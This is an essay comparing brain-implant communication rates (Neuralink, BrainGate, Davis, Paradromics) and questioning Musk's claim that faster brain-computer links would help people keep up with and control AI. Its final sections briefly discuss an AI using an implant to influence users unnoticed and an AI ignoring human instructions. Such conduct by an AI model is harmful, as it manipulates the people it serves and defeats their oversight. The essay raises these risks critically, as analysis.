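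In October 2026, Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second by a participant it calls P15. The previous record was 10.39, according to Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*. Neuralink says the new record beats what most able-bodied people can do. This is a fair sign that the implant has caught up with the mouse, although it compares the best participant's best score with other people's ordinary performance.

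Participants may have benefited more from new software announced at the same time, which Neuralink trained on more than 50,000 hours of their brain recordings. They had been spending about ten minutes a day on calibration. With the new software, some needed only about ten minutes a week.

Neuralink also demonstrated a cursor that jumps. *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила* (Antipov, 2026) explains that the system tries to identify the object the user wants and moves the cursor straight to it. This saves the time spent steering the cursor across the screen with an imaginary hand, but the user still has to find the object and decide to select it.

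### Typing and speaking

Implants can also produce text without a cursor. In a trial by BrainGate, a group of universities and hospitals that has tested implants since the 2000s, two paralysed people tried to move their fingers as if typing on an ordinary keyboard. Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues report in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) that one reached 110 characters a minute, or 22 words, after as few as 30 practice sentences. The other reached 47 characters a minute. Nature Asia puts the faster rate at 81 percent of an able-bodied person's typing speed on a smartphone.

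The faster typist could still speak, and dictation would have been several times as fast as typing. It was therefore the better way for them to enter text, except when they wanted privacy.

Speech implants are faster than typing implants because people need fewer separate movements to say a word than to spell it:

| Implant | Words per minute | Errors | Bits per second, at five per word | Source |
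|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing, faster participant | 22 | 1.6% of words | About 2 | Scientific American |
| UC Davis speech, everyday use at home | 56 | 47% of sentences not exactly right at first | About 5 | Card and colleagues |
| Stanford speech, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% of words | About 5 | 江流川 |
| Neuralink speech, first week | 75 | 5.8% of words | About 6 | 江流川 |
| UC San Francisco speech, 2023 | 78 | 25% of words | 6 to 7 | Scientific American |

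The bits-per-second figures are slightly too high because they count wrong words as correct. For comparison, volunteers in a large typing study averaged 51 words a minute, and people in recorded conversations spoke nearly 200.

Neuralink's speech result, published on October 28, 2026, comes from one person with ALS in the first week after surgery. 江流川 (2026) points out in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* that Neuralink has not said whether 75 words a minute was a peak or an average, or whether the participant was reading sentences from a screen.

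Decoding is much more accurate when the participant reads prompts, as the Davis trial shows. At best, the decoder got 99.2 percent of words right in prompted sentences. The participant's sentences at home averaged 10.7 words, so if errors were equally rare there and occurred at random, about 92 percent of those sentences should have been exactly right. The actual figure was 53 percent. He corrected another 13 percent himself and rated 26 percent as mostly correct. Part of the gap is due to an older decoder, which he used for most of the study. He also judged the results strictly and would not mark a sentence correct if it said "cats" when he had meant "cat".

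Even so, the implant changed his life. Before the surgery, he communicated at 6.8 words a minute through people trained to understand him and 6.3 with a mouse he controlled by moving his head. Over 19 months, he used the implant for more than 3,800 hours, said almost two million words and kept a full-time job.

At 56 words a minute, those two million words would take about 580 hours, or 15 percent of the time the system was on. The rest included time when he was using his computer or silent. A faster decoder might therefore add little to how much he says, but it could help him reply in time. Words appear on his screen about a fifth of a second after he attempts them, but the system typically takes another 1.8 seconds to finalize a sentence, or about five seconds if it is long. The gap between speakers in ordinary conversation is about 0.2 seconds, so someone else could change the subject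 during a five-second delay.

### Two hundred bits per second in sheep

*Think Fast*, from Neuralink's rival Paradromics, reports more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, and more than 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds. The company says this is 10 to 20 times the rate in clinical trials by BrainGate and Neuralink.

*SONIC* (Perkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers played rapid sequences of pure tones to sheep with implants in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. The researchers then used a neural network to predict from the brain signals which tones the sheep had heard. The score is the amount of information the predictions gave about the tones. In a demonstration, the researchers assigned each letter a sequence of five tones, played a text to a sheep in this code, and recovered the text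 from its brain signals.

The researchers chose the tones and the text, so the sheep experiment measures how much information the device can read out of a brain after someone else has put it in. The sheep didn't have to choose anything, whereas Neuralink's participants, though also following instructions from a screen, had to find each target and act on it. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because only Neuralink's includes the time a person takes to carry out a task.

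Paradromics cautions that the results "cannot be expected to generalize directly to other applications". The company says it plans to place the device in the motor cortex of people who can't speak, where both the signals and the task will differ.

The benchmark is still useful because it suggests that the hardware could carry more information than speech requires. If people with this implant communicate at 10 bits per second, the device probably won't be limiting their speed.

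### Musk's forecast

In his August 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Musk said implants would soon reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* quotes him predicting that implants would beat the world record "by orders of magnitude".

Neuralink's cursor record rose from 9.51 bits per second in June 2024 to 11.32 in October 2026, an increase of 19 percent in 28 months. At that growth rate, it would reach 100 bits per second in the mid-2050s. Implants have sometimes improved much faster. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, a review of the field, shows text speeds rising from three characters a minute in 2000 to 60 words a minute in 2023. But those gains were in catching up with what a healthy body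 can do, and Musk predicts that implants will far surpass it.

The grid test shows how hard that would be. People rest their eyes on one spot for about a quarter of a second, so they can look at roughly four targets per second. Suppose an implant selected each target the instant its user looked at it. On a grid of 1,000 squares, each selection would count for about 10 bits, so the user would score about 40 bits per second. Scoring 100 bits per second would take 25 bits per selection, which requires a grid of about 34 million squares, or four times the number of pixels on a 4K television.

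A million bits per second is even harder to imagine as communication, because at one bit per character it would be about two novels every second. An implant could transmit that much data, and TechNewsLit describes an early Paradromics device that recorded 26 billion bits per second of raw signals. But it is unclear whether a person could have that much to say each second.

### Whether the brain holds a faster stream of thought

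Musk's forecast assumes that people already think much faster than they can speak or type, and that an implant would let them communicate those thoughts faster. Jiang uses the term "BCI I/O myth" for the assumption that communication will increase in step with an implant's capacity. Jiang distinguishes three quantities, each smaller than the last: the signals an implant records, the brain states that software can identify from them, and the information that a person recognises and confirms as what they wanted to say.

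The Davis implant records far more data than its text output conveys. Its 256 electrodes take 7.7 million measurements per second, or about 120 million bits per second if each measurement takes 16 bits. The decoder then chooses among about 40 possibilities 12.5 times per second, which could convey at most 67 bits per second. The resulting text carries about five bits per second. More electrodes would increase the amount of data recorded and could make the text more accurate, but they would not give the man more to say.

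Confirming what an implant decodes also takes time. Someone in a meeting may think of a rude reply, a polite one and a joke before saying anything. An implant that could read all three would decode faster than speech, but the person wants to say only one of them. If they had to read each sentence before approving it, they could send text no faster than they can read, about 20 bits per second. They could skip the check if they trusted the decoder, as people mostly trust themselves when speaking, but then the decoder would have to tell a considered remark from a passing thought.

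Zheng and Meister, who estimate human information throughput at about 10 bits per second, expect little benefit from a faster link between brain and computer. Jiang reports their half-joking suggestion that language sent through a Neuralink implant with a vast number of electrodes might be no faster than a phone call.

Existing trials can't settle the matter, because nearly all of them decode attempts to move. An implant that reads commands meant for the tongue or fingers will tend to be limited by how fast they can move. The Davis participant sped up from about 30 words a minute to more than 50 when he stopped trying to make sounds and only moved his face. His body had been slowing him down, but he has a disease that makes speaking exhausting, and his new speed was only about a quarter of the pace of ordinary conversation. A better test would give people who can speak normally an implant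 that reads what they mean to say, and measure whether they convey more with it than by talking, but brain surgery on healthy volunteers would be hard to justify for that purpose.

An implant might help most with thoughts that people struggle to put into words. Someone planning a kitchen could send a picture of what they imagine instead of describing it. The file might contain a million bits, but the person would have decided only a few details, such as the position of the window and the colour of the cupboards. The software would have to invent the rest, including the number of tiles. The picture could still save a long conversation with the builder.

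#### The limit on taking information in

Musk concentrates on output, but people who want to understand AI need to take in much more than they send. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that faster input would not help much either. The eyes already deliver millions of bits per second to a part of the brain that is very good at interpreting them. The slow step is making sense of the information, and an implant would not speed that up. A lawyer who received a 300-page contract in one second would still have to work out what it meant.

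Bostrom also considered sending meanings directly into the brain, with no need for interpretation. He pointed out that computers can exchange files because they share standard formats, whereas each brain develops its own way of representing ideas. Neuralink has encountered a simple version of this problem with participants who were only imagining movements. Training its decoders on pooled recordings from several participants did not improve live control.

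Skills are even harder to transfer. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose brain activity is suited to their own hands. Another person would have different fingers, muscles and habits, so copying the activity would not produce the same performance. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice but not replace it. He leaves open whether an implant could write facts into memory.

Musk could answer that an AI layer would do the interpreting and give the person only its conclusions, but a short conclusion doesn't need a fast link. If the AI has reduced the contract to "don't sign until they remove clause 14", the lawyer can read that on a phone in a few seconds.

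#### The implant makers' reply

Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, accepts much of this, even though his company sells fast implants. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he writes that if people decide as slowly as Zheng and Meister say, a 100-bit-per-second modem from 1959 could transmit everything a person wants to do. He adds that this seems to upend accounts of implants as a way to transcend the human condition, because those accounts assume that slow input and output are what limit people.

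One of his other reasons to build them is that an implant may need to record a lot of data to extract a little, just as a speed camera has to take a sharp photograph to read the few characters on a number plate. Jiang agrees, and thinks richer recordings will make implants more accurate and reliable even when the message carries only tens of bits per second.

Angle's other reason is that people care about more than finishing a task. Zheng and Meister had suggested that a paralysed person could control a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken commands, such as one for a sip of beer. Angle replies that many people would rather move the arm themselves. He imagines a fairground game in which players throw a basketball into one hoop when they see a cat and another when they see a dog. Each decision is a single bit, so a player could say "left" or "right" and let a robot throw, but then the game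 would be no fun.

This is a good argument for implants that restore movement or sight. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) similarly describes the company's goal as giving people with quadriplegia better control of their devices. But the argument gives little support to premise 5, because the pleasure of throwing a ball doesn't help anyone keep up with an AI.

### Whether a faster link would keep people in charge

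Musk claims that faster communication with machines would help people control AI and improve its alignment. The claim has some merit. Jiang notes that implants may learn to detect emotions, shifts of attention and the brain's response to errors before a person reports them. For example, if an AI proposed moving house, it could detect the user's dismay at giving away the dog and revise the plan before the user finished reading it.

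But a person's reaction can differ from their decision. A patient may dread a root canal that a dentist recommends and still want it. An AI that acted on the dread would serve the patient badly, so it would have to ask, and the link would save very little time because the patient would still have to think about the answer.

The larger difficulty is that information about people's wishes helps only if the AI aims to act on it. A link doesn't change the aims of the AI or company at the other end, and it can serve bad aims as well as good ones. A company that could detect a customer's excitement before the customer did would have a powerful way to sell things. If an implant could also send signals into the brain, it would give an AI a new way to influence its user, and a faster link would make that influence harder to notice.

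#### Altman and "The Merge"

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a different argument for merging in "The Merge", a blog post from December 2017. He expected people and superhuman AI to come into conflict if both wanted to be the dominant species, and thought a merger was probably the best outcome because it would put them on the same team. He didn't think merging required surgery, and wrote that people might put electrodes in their brains or just become very close friends with a chatbot.

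Altman also thought the merger had already begun. His evidence was that phones direct what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. If these are examples of merging, they give little reason to expect it to keep people in control, because in each one the technology steers the person.

Joining two parties does not give them the same aims or equal power. When a large company merges with a small one, the small company's managers may find a year later that nobody consults them. Someone connected to a far more capable AI might be in a similar position, especially if the combined system worked faster without using the brain.

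Altman has since co-founded Merge Labs, which launched publicly in January 2026 with OpenAI among its investors. It plans to connect to brain cells using molecules and ultrasound, which could reach more of the brain with less damage than electrodes. That might eventually remove one of the main objections to implants, that healthy people have little reason to risk surgery. The question about aims would remain, and Merge Labs raises another about ownership, because OpenAI would have a stake in both the AI and the link to it.

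In *The Merge*, a profile of Arbaugh that borrows the same phrase, the journalist Ashlee Vance calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg" and describes him as having AI fused into his brain. Arbaugh told Vance that he liked the idea of becoming a cyborg. His implant does less than Vance's description suggests. It lets him move a cursor, which he can use to open the same chatbots as everyone else.

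#### Russell's and Schneider's objections

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of merging with AI that if people need brain surgery just to survive a threat from their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. He proposed building AI systems that aim only to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. Such a system would have a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off.

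Russell's remark suggests that implants address the wrong part of the problem, though it doesn't show that they would fail. If researchers can build an AI that defers to people, a few spoken sentences will usually be enough to direct it, whereas an AI without that deference may ignore instructions however quickly they arrive. A faster link would matter most with an AI that tries to help but often misunderstands, and even then better questions might help as much.

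The philosopher Susan Schneider objected in *Artificial You* (2019) that someone who merged with AI might not survive the process. Nobody knows whether computer chips can support conscious experience. If they can't, a person who gradually replaced parts of their brain with chips to enhance themselves might lose consciousness without anyone else noticing. Even if chips can be conscious, the original person might cease to exist and be replaced by a new person with the same memories.

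Schneider's objection hardly applies to today's implants. Arbaugh's device reads signals from his motor cortex without replacing any of it, so there is no reason to doubt that he is the same person. The objection becomes more serious as machines take over more of the thinking. To make a person a match for advanced AI, Musk's "tertiary layer" would have to do much of that thinking, and the more it did, the harder it would be to say that the person had kept up.
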